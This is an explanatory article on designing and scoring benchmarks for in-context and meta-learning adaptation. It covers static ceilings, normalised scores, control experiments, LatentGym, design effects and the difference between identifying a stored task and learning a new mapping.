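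ML10 trains an agent on ten kinds of task and tests it on five others, while ML45 trains on 45 and tests on five others. The agent is not told which kind of task it is facing, but by common convention it can see the goal position. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, showing the goal in ML10 and ML45 but hiding it in ML1. *MATE* (2026) also includes goal information in ML10.

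An agent that can see the goal must still infer what to do there, for example whether to press a button or turn a dial. The observation may reveal part of this too, because it includes the positions of objects, and different kinds of task can have recognisably different layouts. In the five held-out kinds of task, the agent must also carry out movements it has not practised. Seeing the goal makes these movements easier but does not show the agent how to perform them.

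Najar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference matters. Their agent updates a memory during each attempt at a task, and they tested it with these updates switched off. Switching them off made little difference on ML10, which they attribute to the visible goal and to task types that are easy to tell apart after training. On the ML1 pushing task, where the goal was hidden, the agent without updates did much worse on its first attempt and was still behind after 25. In both tests it could still carry summaries from one attempt to the next, so the ML10 result doesn't show that the agent needed no evidence there. But a good ML10 score under this convention is weak evidence that an agent can find a hidden goal.

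Papers differ in what information they give the agent. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) treats the goal as hidden in meta-learning, while in multi-task learning the agent sees both the goal and a task label. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses MT10, a multi-task test with the same ten tasks in training and evaluation, but hides the goal and gives one of its agents the task label. The software supports all of these choices, and the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide describes versions of each environment with the goal visible and with the goal replaced by zeros.

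| Test | Goal position | Kind of task | What the agent has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 in the Farama Foundation documentation | hidden | always the same | goal position |
| ML10 in Najar and colleagues and *MATE* | visible | hidden | kind of task |
| MT10 in McLean and colleagues | visible | given | neither |
| MT10 in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, agent with task label | hidden | given | goal position |

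Two studies can therefore report success rates under the same benchmark name but test different abilities. Meta-World's reward functions have also changed. McLean and colleagues found that an undocumented update had replaced the originals, and that researchers then compared results across the two versions. One multi-task method, PaCo, scored 26% on MT10 with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones. Many meta-learning agents use their past rewards to work out the task, so a new reward function also changes the evidence they have about it.

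A static solution can sometimes succeed even when the goal is hidden. If an attempt counts as a success as soon as the arm reaches the goal, a fixed sweeping movement could pass through many possible goals in one attempt. Designers can limit this by shortening the attempts or requiring the arm to stop at the goal. Goal-switch accuracy closes the same loophole for LIBERO.

### What designers trade off

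Adding mappings makes a benchmark harder to solve from memory, but it also increases the evidence a model needs. *Concept Drift Adaptation by Exploiting Historical Knowledge* (2017) gives a template for generating rules over the 27 STAGGER objects. Each rule has one condition on colour, one on shape and one on size, such as "colour is red" or "size is not small", and joins them with "and" or "or". With six possible conditions for each attribute and four ways to join them, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 864 rules. The set also contains the opposite of every rule, so half the rules label each object "yes" and the other half label it "no". The static ceiling is therefore 50% if all the rules are equally likely.

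| Possible rules for the 27 objects | Number of rules | Static ceiling | Labels needed to be certain of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three STAGGER rules | 3 | 69% | 2, if well chosen |
| All rules from the template | 864 | 50% | at least 10 |
| Every possible way to label the objects | 134,217,728 | 50% | 27 |

A model can store three rules, and then it needs the examples only to identify which one applies. At the other extreme, when all assignments of labels are equally likely, as with the sixteen in the toy problem, even 26 labels give no information about the last object. The test then measures only whether a model can remember the labels it has received. The template lies between these extremes because it has too many rules to identify one from a few examples, but the rules share enough structure for a model to predict the labels of objects whose labels it has not yet seen.

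Designers also choose how much the tasks overlap. One example is enough to tell complete opposites apart, as with tasks A and B in the toy problem. But "green or circular" and "medium or large" agree on 14 of the 27 objects, so a random example fails to separate them 52% of the time, and the ceiling for a fixed solution on this pair alone is 76%. Overlap therefore raises the ceiling and makes the current rule harder to identify. Designers may still want some overlap, because real tasks seldom reverse every answer, and a model that has learned only to flip all its answers would pass a test built from opposites.

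The right amount of evidence depends on what the designer wants to measure. Even a perfect learner fails when given too little, so a low score is not informative about the model. Slow and fast learners may score the same if they are given plenty. Designers can avoid choosing one amount by testing after each new example and comparing the model's score with the best possible score at that point. For the three STAGGER rules, the best possible score is 69% with no examples and 80% after one random example.

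Designers also choose how much the held-out mappings differ from the training ones. In the basic ML1 setup that *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) describes, the 50 training goals and 50 test goals come from the same region, so a test goal may be very close to one the agent has practised. A harder version removes an inner block of that region from training. The agent then has no practice with goals inside the block, although they still lie between positions it knows, and the task is still to reach or push towards a point.

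## How can scores show that a model adapted?

An accuracy of 92% means little on a benchmark of contradictory tasks until it is compared with what a static solution could get. A normalised score does this by measuring how much of the room above the static ceiling a model has used:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{static ceiling}}{1-\text{static ceiling}}$$

A score of 0 means the model matched the best static solution, and 1 means it got every answer right. If the best static solution reaches 90% accuracy, a model with 92% accuracy scores (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2. With five shuffled labels, the best static solution reaches only 20%, so a model with 92% accuracy scores 0.9 and one with 36% scores 0.2.

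A high ceiling also magnifies chance variation. With 400 independent questions, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. On the normalised scale, that margin is only 0.03 if the ceiling is 20%, but 0.27 if the ceiling is 90%, so a score of 0.2 over the higher ceiling could easily be luck.

The top of the scale also needs care, because a score of 1 may be impossible. In the three-rule STAGGER problem, a perfect reasoner given one random example averages 80% accuracy, which is a normalised score of 0.35. A fairer scale would replace the 1 in the denominator with the best accuracy the evidence allows.

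A model can adapt and still get a negative score. Suppose a model gets 60% without task evidence and 80% with it, on a test with a 90% ceiling. Its normalised score is −1, even though the evidence helped it a great deal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by using the model's own accuracy without examples in place of the ceiling. They tested models that read both pictures and text. On photo-like pictures of animals in the wrong colours, 16 examples raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL 32B, from 70.0% to 96.7%, removing 89% of its errors. On animals in their usual colours, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, which means it made 46% more errors.

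Neither version of the score shows how a model improved. The small transformer that stalled at 75% on three tasks had a normalised score of about 0.6, but it couldn't connect the labels in its context to their items. To find out how a model improved, researchers need controls that change the evidence and check whether the answers change as they should.

### The controls

The simplest control removes only the task evidence. If accuracy hardly falls, the model didn't need the evidence. If accuracy stays clearly above the static ceiling, the remaining input reveals the task. Measuring accuracy before adaptation, which exposed memorisation in MAML, is a version of this control.

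Removing examples also shortens the prompt, so researchers may need to replace them with something of the same length. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 32B to count animals' legs in pictures, some of them edited to show an unusual number. It got 32% right without examples and 54% with 16 of them. When blank images replaced the example pictures, it got 28%, so the longer prompt didn't explain the gain. With 16 examples of naming animals' colours instead, it got only 35%, so practice at answering other questions about animals didn't explain the gain either.

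Examples can also help by showing which labels are possible or how to format an answer. To rule out this explanation, researchers keep the examples but shuffle their labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that random labels worked about as well as correct ones, so the language models it tested were not getting the mapping from the examples. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of shuffling depended on model size. On simple pictures, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 81.1% without examples and 57.5% with 32 examples whose labels were shuffled. The smallest, with 2 billion, scored 63.7% and 63.4%. The large model's score fell because it was following the shuffled labels.

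When there are few examples, shuffling their labels can produce valid examples of another task. In the toy problem, task A labels the circle 0 and the square 1. Swapping those labels produces two valid examples of task B, so a model that adapts will confidently give task B's answers. The designer should check that the shuffled examples don't fit any of the possible mappings.

In a separate control, researchers deliberately give the model examples from another task. This rules out the possibility that wrong labels merely confuse the model. The examples are coherent, so a model that adapts should switch to the other task's answers. Researchers should score its answers against both tasks' answer keys.

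*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) made this swap with a simulated robot, replacing 20 demonstrations of the current task with 20 of a different one. The success rate fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight held-out tasks and from 87.9% to 1.7% on twelve others. The robot depended on its demonstrations, but it is unclear from these figures whether it attempted the other task or simply failed. The swap could not lower the success rate on five of the eight held-out tasks, because the robot never succeeded at them even with the right demonstrations.

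A test that changes the mapping partway through a session needs a comparison run in which the mapping stays the same. One of the agent tests discussed later includes such a run. Accuracy can fall late in a session even without a switch, because the context has grown long or the questions have become harder. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% after a switch, but also falls from 90% to 80% at the same point without one, the switch accounts for only 20 of the 30 points lost. The comparison run also shows whether a model changes its answers for no reason.

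The last control deletes one piece of evidence at a time to see which answers depend on it. In the STAGGER problem, for example, if a large green square and a small green square both get "yes", the rule must be "green or circular". Without the small square, the rule could also be "medium or large". If the model's answers depend on the evidence, it should then keep its answers for the 14 objects on which the two rules agree and become uncertain about the other 13. If it remains just as accurate on those 13, it must be getting the rule from somewhere else.

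The table below gives *invented* results for three models on a test with five classes and five labels. Training used five mappings, each shifting the labels by a different number of places. The held-out mappings give each class a label at random. Each model gets two labelled examples of every class as evidence. The static model ignores these examples, the task identifier uses them to choose one of the five stored mappings, and the learner copies the pairings in them.

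| Invented accuracy | Static model | Task identifier | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mapping, correct examples | 20% | 98% | 95% |
| No examples | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Shuffled labels | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Another training task's examples, scored by the current task | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| The same answers, scored by the other task | 20% | 98% | 95% |
| Examples of the class in question deleted | 20% | 98% | 21% |
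| Held-out mapping, correct examples | 20% | 46% | 94% |

Removing, shuffling or swapping the examples separates the static model from the other two, but not the identifier from the learner. The identifier has the higher normalised score on training mappings, 0.98 against 0.94. Deleting one class's examples separates them because the identifier can identify the mapping from the other four classes and retrieve the missing label. Held-out mappings also separate them, but imperfectly. The stored mapping that best fits the examples is correct for 46% of the classes on average, so an identifier can beat the 20% ceiling on mappings it was not trained on.

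### Deleting evidence from linguistic puzzles

Deleting a piece is informative only if the researcher knows which answers depend on it. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, estimated this dependence for puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. The examples are meant to contain everything the solver needs.

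The researchers give each example a Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that would lose a necessary word if that example were deleted. They treat a word as necessary if it appears in the question or its official answer, and as lost if no other example contains it. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need that word, so the example's score is 2.

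The researchers chose 53 puzzles in 52 languages, with an average of 16 examples each. They call 46 of the puzzles fragile because at least one example had a score above zero. The other seven were robust, meaning that no single deletion would remove a necessary word. Each model attempted every puzzle three times, once in full, once with a random example deleted, and once with the highest-scoring example deleted. The researchers told the models to use only the information in the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if it was not enough. A further test removed all the examples.

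| Average share of exactly correct answers | Full puzzle | Random example deleted | Most damaging example deleted | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 27.0% |

Only Gemini's score dropped by a statistically significant amount between the full puzzles and those with the most damaging deletions. The models also rarely admitted that information was missing. Of the 106 shortened puzzles, Claude declined to answer 21 whose full versions it had answered, Gemini declined two and GPT-5.4 none. Claude's refusals were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't track how damaging the deletions were.

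The average score should drop only slightly, because a deletion damages only some of a puzzle's questions. Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles and also asked each model whether the original answers still held after the deletion. In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well as before after a deletion it had judged damaging. Its score rose in seven of these, with the most striking rise on Cherokee, from 70% to 90%.

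Majmudar and Filatova leave several explanations open. The puzzles and their answers are public, so a model may have memorised them. It may have already learned something about the language or a better-known related one. It may also have inferred the missing word from the remaining examples, because the score treats each space-separated word as one unit. Permyak words, for instance, consist of a stem and several endings, and those parts can recur in other examples even if the whole word doesn't.

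Chance is another possible explanation, since each model solved each version only once. The 14 ties are even weaker evidence, because losing the example couldn't lower a model's score if it already had the damaged question wrong. On the Saisiyat puzzle, for instance, Gemini scored zero both before and after. Scoring the damaged questions separately would be a more direct test. But Gemini lost 46 points in the no-examples column, which is clear evidence that the models use the examples as a whole.

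These puzzles do not contradict one another. A Pali sentence has the same translation whichever examples come with it, so a model could have learned the answer elsewhere. If the benchmark's designer picks the mapping at random, no outside source contains it.

### LatentGym: sequences of tasks with a known hidden rule

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) argue that experimenters can't interpret a failure to adapt unless they know what there was to learn. An agent may fail to improve over a series of tasks because the tasks had too little in common, because it missed what they had in common, or because it noticed this but failed to act on it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

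Their main example is a number-guessing game. In each of ten rounds, an agent looks for a number between 1 and 1000 and learns after every guess whether the target is higher or lower. The target is always 137 or 793, but the agent isn't told this. Binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, takes about nine guesses, while an agent that notices the repetition needs only one or two. Other sequences can have the same instructions but different targets, so no fixed opening guess is best in all of them.

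LatentGym contains seven text games, including Wordle, Hangman and Mastermind. The experimenter sets the hidden rule for a sequence, the number of rounds and the feedback after each round. The feedback either shows only how well the agent did or also reveals the answer. The prompt can leave out the hidden rule, hint that there may be one, or describe it. The agent's weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only through its context.

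Raw reward can hide a complete failure to adapt. In number guessing, the reward is 1 minus 0.02 for each guess. In one run, the targets were always 592, 781 or 926. GPT-4o started every round shown from that run with the same midpoint guess, but it still averaged 0.84. An agent that knew the three numbers would average about 0.97, because it could guess 781 first and, if that was wrong, tell from the reply which of the other two was right. Binary search earns 0.84, so GPT-4o's normalised score would be close to zero.

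Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also restarted binary search when the prompt mentioned no pattern. A hint didn't change GPT-4o's approach. In another version with a range up to 10,365, Gemini noted before the tenth round that all earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but it still guessed 5,365 and took 13 guesses. In a game where the best of five buttons alternated between red and purple, Claude identified the two colours but at one point chose yellow.

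More information sometimes made things worse. The table compares single runs of each model on the same sequence.

| Model | Game | Total reward with a hint | Total reward with the fullest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accept the highest of a series of values, 10 rounds | 5.93 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Find the best button, 10 rounds | 6.65 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change one word into another, 5 rounds | 4.85 | 2.63 |

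Mittal and colleagues conclude that the models apply explicit information too rigidly, but the evidence is thin because they ran each condition only five times and picked these runs to illustrate failures. Even in the fullest description of the button game, they told Claude only that the best colour changed in a predictable pattern, not that it alternated. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the runs are better evidence of what LatentGym can detect than of what models can do now.

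The training experiments are more systematic. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, either on single rounds or on whole sequences, where exploring early could raise later rewards. In number guessing, total reward over ten rounds was 2.23 before training, 3.36 after training on single rounds and 5.78 after training on sequences. Only the sequence-trained model improved as it played, and its reward was 75% higher in the final round than in the first. With a hidden rule that wasn't in its training, it still scored 6.11, against 4.03 for the single-round model. Transfer to a new game was weaker. A model trained on sequences from three other games scored 3.57 in number guessing, against 2.97 for the untrained model.

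To find the source of the advantage, Mittal and colleagues let one agent play the first rounds and then gave its full history to another. Changing the first agent tests how well it gathers information, and changing the second tests how well it uses the history it receives. In number guessing, replacing the single-round model with the sequence-trained one raised later rewards by 13–30% when the sequence-trained model played second, but by only 1–17% when it played first. In Hangman, gathering information mattered more. However, the second agent may score higher because it is better at the game, rather than because it uses the history well. Giving it a history produced under a different hidden rule would help to separate these explanations.

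### Learning curves and recovery after a switch

A learning curve shows accuracy or reward after each new piece of evidence, and it is easiest to interpret when the best possible score at each point is known. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little sign of learning in models that repeatedly played the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, but the rules of such a complex game don't show how fast a player should improve.

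The rise from the first round to the last is a poor summary of such a curve. Mittal and colleagues warn that a model that starts strong has much less room to improve than one that starts weak. In Hangman, their untrained model improved by 33% over a sequence and the model trained on other games by only 5%, but the trained model earned more in total. A curve can also rise because the later tasks are easier, so designers should vary the order. They can also subtract the score of the same system without memory, as Snorkel AI's *continual learning bench* does.

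After a mapping switch, the useful measure is how many questions a model needs to regain its earlier accuracy. Average accuracy can hide this. If every answer reverses after question 95 of 100, a model that keeps applying the original mapping still scores 95%. If the switch comes after question 50, the same model scores 50%, while one that recovers after ten errors scores 90% and one that recovers after two scores 98%.

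A model can abandon its rule too readily, however. If one in ten feedback messages is wrong, a model that abandons its rule after a single error will recover quickly from a real switch, but it will also drop a correct rule about once every ten questions. The run without a switch measures how often these false alarms occur. A fair test therefore reports both recovery time and false alarms, and compares them with the best results possible given how reliable the feedback is.

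### How many mappings does a test need?

A thousand questions sound like plenty, but they may all come from ten mappings. If a model misreads the evidence for one mapping, it will get many of that mapping's questions wrong together, so those answers don't count as independent observations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

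$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(n-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions per mapping and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a mapping. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. The results for 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.5 are:

| Mappings | Questions per mapping | Equivalent independent questions |
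|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten mappings and this correlation, the equivalent number can't exceed 20, no matter how many questions the designer adds. If the answers within each mapping were perfectly correlated, each mapping would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves a similar result for leaderboards, where adding tasks to each benchmark can't remove the variation between benchmarks.

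*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for the usual adjusted formulas. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. About 50 independently drawn mappings is therefore a sensible minimum, though not a guarantee. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail on small tests with grouped questions and recommends modelling the groups directly. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead of single answers. The mappings also have to be independent in substance. A rule and its exact opposite are two mappings, but a model that has learned one has little left to learn about the other.

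Contradictory tasks also reuse the same inputs by design, which can make a score's margin of error too narrow to apply to new inputs. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, using tests that teach a model new image classes from a few examples. Researchers usually build hundreds of these tasks from one collection of images, so the same image turns up repeatedly. On a set of 840 texture images, one method's margin of error was 0.52 percentage points with reuse and 4.50 without. Part of the difference arises because fewer tasks are possible without reuse, but the narrower margin also covers only how much the score would vary if the test were repeated on the same images.

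Lafargue and colleagues recommend comparing methods on the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one, since a task that is hard for one method is often hard for another. Pairing runs in this way also strengthens the controls. *Similar Is Not Useful* ran its robot on the held-out tasks in 160 matched pairs, with the right demonstrations in one run of each pair and the wrong ones in the other. The robot succeeded only with the right demonstrations in 41 pairs, and only with the wrong ones in none.

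## Can a model score well without learning anything new?

A model that beats the static ceiling must be using the task evidence, but it may need very little of it. In *task identification*, the model has stored a list of mappings in its weights and uses the examples only to pick one. In *relabelling*, the model already sorts the inputs into the right categories and uses the examples only to find out which label each category has in the current task. Both count as adaptation, but neither requires the ability to learn a rule or category that is new to the model.

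### How little evidence the choice takes

If *N* mappings are equally likely, identifying the correct one takes log₂ *N* bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

| What the evidence has to settle | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three STAGGER rules applies | 3 | 1.6 |
| Which of five label shifts applies | 5 | 2.3 |
| Which permutation of five labels applies | 120 | 6.9 |
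| Which of 8,192 stored tasks is current | 8,192 | 13.0 |
| How an arbitrary rule labels the 27 STAGGER objects | 134,217,728 | 27.0 |
| Where 16 words sit on a 4-by-4 grid | about 21 trillion | 44.3 |

In the permutation test, the first labelled example supplies 2.3 bits. An example from a second class supplies 2.0, because one label is already taken, and examples from a third and fourth class supply 1.6 and 1.0. Together these four examples supply 6.9 bits, which is enough for a model that already recognises the five classes to match each one to its label.

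These figures cover only the choice among solutions the model already has. Storing solutions to 8,192 tasks takes far more than 13 bits, but the model learned them before the test began.

### Choosing from a stored list

A simple guessing problem shows how identifying a task differs from learning a new mapping. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a limited set of urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls, to predict the next ball drawn from the earlier draws. They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The "memorising" predictor identifies the task by assuming that the current urn is one of the training urns and giving more weight to those that fit the draws. The "generalising" predictor allows for any mix of colours.

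Suppose that training contained only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and that the test urn has 60%. If six of the first ten balls are red, the memorising predictor gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the 80% urn and a 76% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor gives 58%. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the two predictions are 80% and 60%, so the extra evidence has moved the memorising predictor further from the correct answer. The memorising predictor is more accurate on a familiar urn, however. After eight reds in ten draws from the 80% urn, it predicts 80%, while the generalising predictor predicts 75%. A benchmark that reuses its training mappings therefore favours a model that identifies which known mapping applies over one that estimates the mapping afresh.

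In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied how many tasks it takes before a network learns something more general. They made large numbers of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every picture by a random matrix, which turns each pixel into a mixture of all the original pixels, and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer read labelled examples from one task and predicted the label of the next picture.

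As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer went through three phases. With few tasks, it solved the training tasks from the first picture and did not improve with more examples. In the second phase, examples helped, but only on training tasks, which indicates task identification. In the third, examples also helped on unseen tasks and on pictures of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. The transformer needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks to reach this phase.

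The first phase was possible because these tasks are not strictly contradictory. Each random matrix gives its pictures a distinctive look, so a single picture can reveal the task. If the researchers had only shuffled the labels, no network could have beaten 10% on the first picture. The distinctive look also explains why a feedforward network that saw one picture at a time could fit many tasks, with the number rising in proportion to its size. However, that network never did well on unseen tasks.

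The table gives accuracy on the hundredth picture after 99 labelled examples, for methods that Kirsch and colleagues tuned or trained on transformed MNIST digits. Chance is 10% in every column.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| VSML, a network with built-in symmetries | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |
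| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |

Kirsch and colleagues attribute the LSTM's weakness to its memory. A recurrent network must compress its input into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access all the examples directly. When they varied the state size, architectures with equally large states performed about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed greatly.

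The general procedure still learned poorly from photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when the researchers first passed the pictures through a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Combining good stored features with learning from examples thus worked best.

Fully contradictory tasks were not the best training data either. When all label permutations were equally likely, training stalled for tens of thousands of steps. Using one fixed permutation for part of each batch removed the stall, and the transformer still learned the general procedure.

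The figure of 8,192 is specific to this set-up. In repeated runs with a smaller transformer, the change came at around 6,000 tasks, where some runs memorised, others generalised, and almost none fell in between. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in a different problem. Their transformer read a sequence of symbols and predicted the next one. Each task had its own table of how likely each symbol was to follow another, so different tasks required different predictions after the same symbol.

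When trained on fewer than about 94 tables, the network learned to identify the current table and recall it. With more than about 7,000 tables, by the researchers' estimate, it would keep a general method that counts what followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. Between those numbers, it learned the general method first, then switched to identifying and recalling tables later in training.

Gibson and colleagues also found that when the network identifies a task, it averages information from the whole sequence into one internal vector. During training, the information in this vector about the current task grew towards log₂ *K* bits for *K* tables, which is exactly enough to specify one table. The researchers then took the vector from a sequence made with table B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence made with table A. The network used table B for its predictions.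 This is stronger evidence of identification than a test score, because the swap directly changed which table the network used without changing the examples.

They also found that identification needs a shorter sequence than the counting method does, so tests with few examples favour identification. When they told the network during training which task was current, the lower threshold rose about tenfold. A task leak in the training data can therefore produce a network that identifies tasks even if the test itself has no leak.

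Language models seem to use different components to recognise a task and to learn it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies two kinds of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Removing one kind destroyed the model's ability to recognise which labels the task used, while removing the other mainly made it choose the wrong one of those labels.

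### Learning from context can fade

A network that has learned to use examples may stop relying on them if training continues. Research on this began with the question of what makes a transformer use its context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues showed a network eight labelled Omniglot characters and asked it to label a ninth. In the basic design, each character kept one label throughout training. The network could store that label in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. Often, it could instead copy the label from the context.

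One test measured whether the model could learn from its context. It used unfamiliar characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could not rely on its weights. Another test measured recall from the weights, using familiar characters with their training labels but leaving them out of the context.

The network relied more on context when the same character appeared several times in a sequence, when there were more characters to store, and when each character varied more in appearance. It also relied more on context when each character had several possible labels. A character kept one label within a sequence but could have a different one in another sequence, which made the tasks contradictory. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not learn from context on any of this data.

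When the network relied more on context, it usually stored less knowledge in its weights. The exception was data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in a language. Trained on that data, the network memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. Its ability to learn from context rose and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling and every training sequence contained the answer. Making the network deeper did not help, and training on more characters only slowed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, much as limiting what the weights could store had helped the meta-learners that did not use their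 examples.

A model that scores well at one stage of training may therefore score worse later, and the training loss doesn't show the drop, so researchers have to repeat the test on copies of the model saved throughout training.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) revises the earlier account of what takes over. It reports that the network continues to use the labels in the context, rather than simply switching to recall, but relies on its weights to decide which label belongs to the character. Like the small transformer that stalled at 75%, the network depends on its context without learning the mapping from it.

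The direction of change also varies by task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports the familiar decline in the use of context on Omniglot, but on sine waves the network relied first on knowledge in its weights and later mainly on the context.

Contradictory tasks rule out the kind of static solution that existed in the Omniglot experiments with fixed labels, so the network can't ignore the evidence altogether. But it can still lose the general method. The symbol tables of Gibson and colleagues contradicted each other, and with a few hundred or a few thousand of them, the network still switched from the general method to a stored list.

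Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Early in training, a network tends towards simple solutions, and one general method is simpler than a long list of tasks. The list gives better predictions on the training tasks, and as training continues, this advantage outweighs its complexity. Their theory predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time until the network switches from the general method to the list.

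Two mathematical models from late 2026 are consistent with this. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, a model learns from documents generated by a fixed set of topics. When the number of topics is above a threshold, the model learns the general solution first, then replaces it with one based on the particular topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, test error rose during training when task diversity was 10 and fell steadily when it was 100.

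### New names for old categories

Held-out mappings expose a model that can only choose from a list of known mappings. They are less effective at detecting relabelling, because a model can apply a new permutation of labels without changing its categories.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* how much of a network MAML needs to change for a new task. They divided the network into the *body*, the layers that turn a picture into features, and the *head*, the final layer that turns those features into labels. The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with five new classes per task.

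| What changes for a new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Body and head (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, after ordinary MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training as well (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

In the last row, the researchers removed the head and labelled each picture by comparing its features with those of the examples. The answers still depended on the examples, although no weights changed. Even when MAML could adapt the whole network, the body's features hardly changed. Their similarity before and after adaptation was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the head.

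The same held for the simulated robot's tasks of running forward and backward. Changing only the head gave an average reward of 363, compared with 170 for changing everything.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, dropped meta-learning. They trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, froze its feature-extracting layers, and fitted a new linear classifier to the few examples in each test task. On Mini-ImageNet, this scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner with the same type of network, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. A second round of training, in which a copy of the network also learned to reproduce the first one's outputs, raised the simple method's scores to 64.8% and 82.1%.

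These scores show that fixed features are enough to compete on this benchmark, but not that ordinary classification always gives the best ones. The 48.7% that Tian and colleagues list for MAML comes from a much smaller network. In the small network Raghu and colleagues used, features from ordinary classification reached only 39.7% with one example per class, while features from MAML reached 48.4%.

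Raghu and colleagues also trained one network on all the tasks together, with a single head and no adaptation. Its features gave 26.5%, worse than the 32.9% from a network with random weights. One likely reason is that the tasks' labels contradict each other, which leaves a shared head almost nothing consistent to learn.

Relabelling is a real form of adaptation, though a shallow one. Raghu and colleagues point out that the head has to change because the same output may stand for a dog in one task and an aeroplane in the next. A model that couldn't relabel couldn't score above the static ceiling.

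Reusing features also involves more than renaming known categories. The Mini-ImageNet test classes never appeared in training, so the network has no ready-made category for them and must use the examples to locate each class among its existing features. Chan and colleagues tested new labels on both familiar and unfamiliar characters. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the familiar ones, which suggests that their network mostly compared pictures and relied little on stored categories.

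Shuffling labels during training can also help a model generalise. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Han and Padó (2024) trained transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They swapped the meanings of the action words from one training sequence to the next, so the models had to work out the current meaning of "jump" from earlier examples. Models trained this way handled new combinations of familiar words better than conventionally trained ones, provided they could not memorise the training examples.

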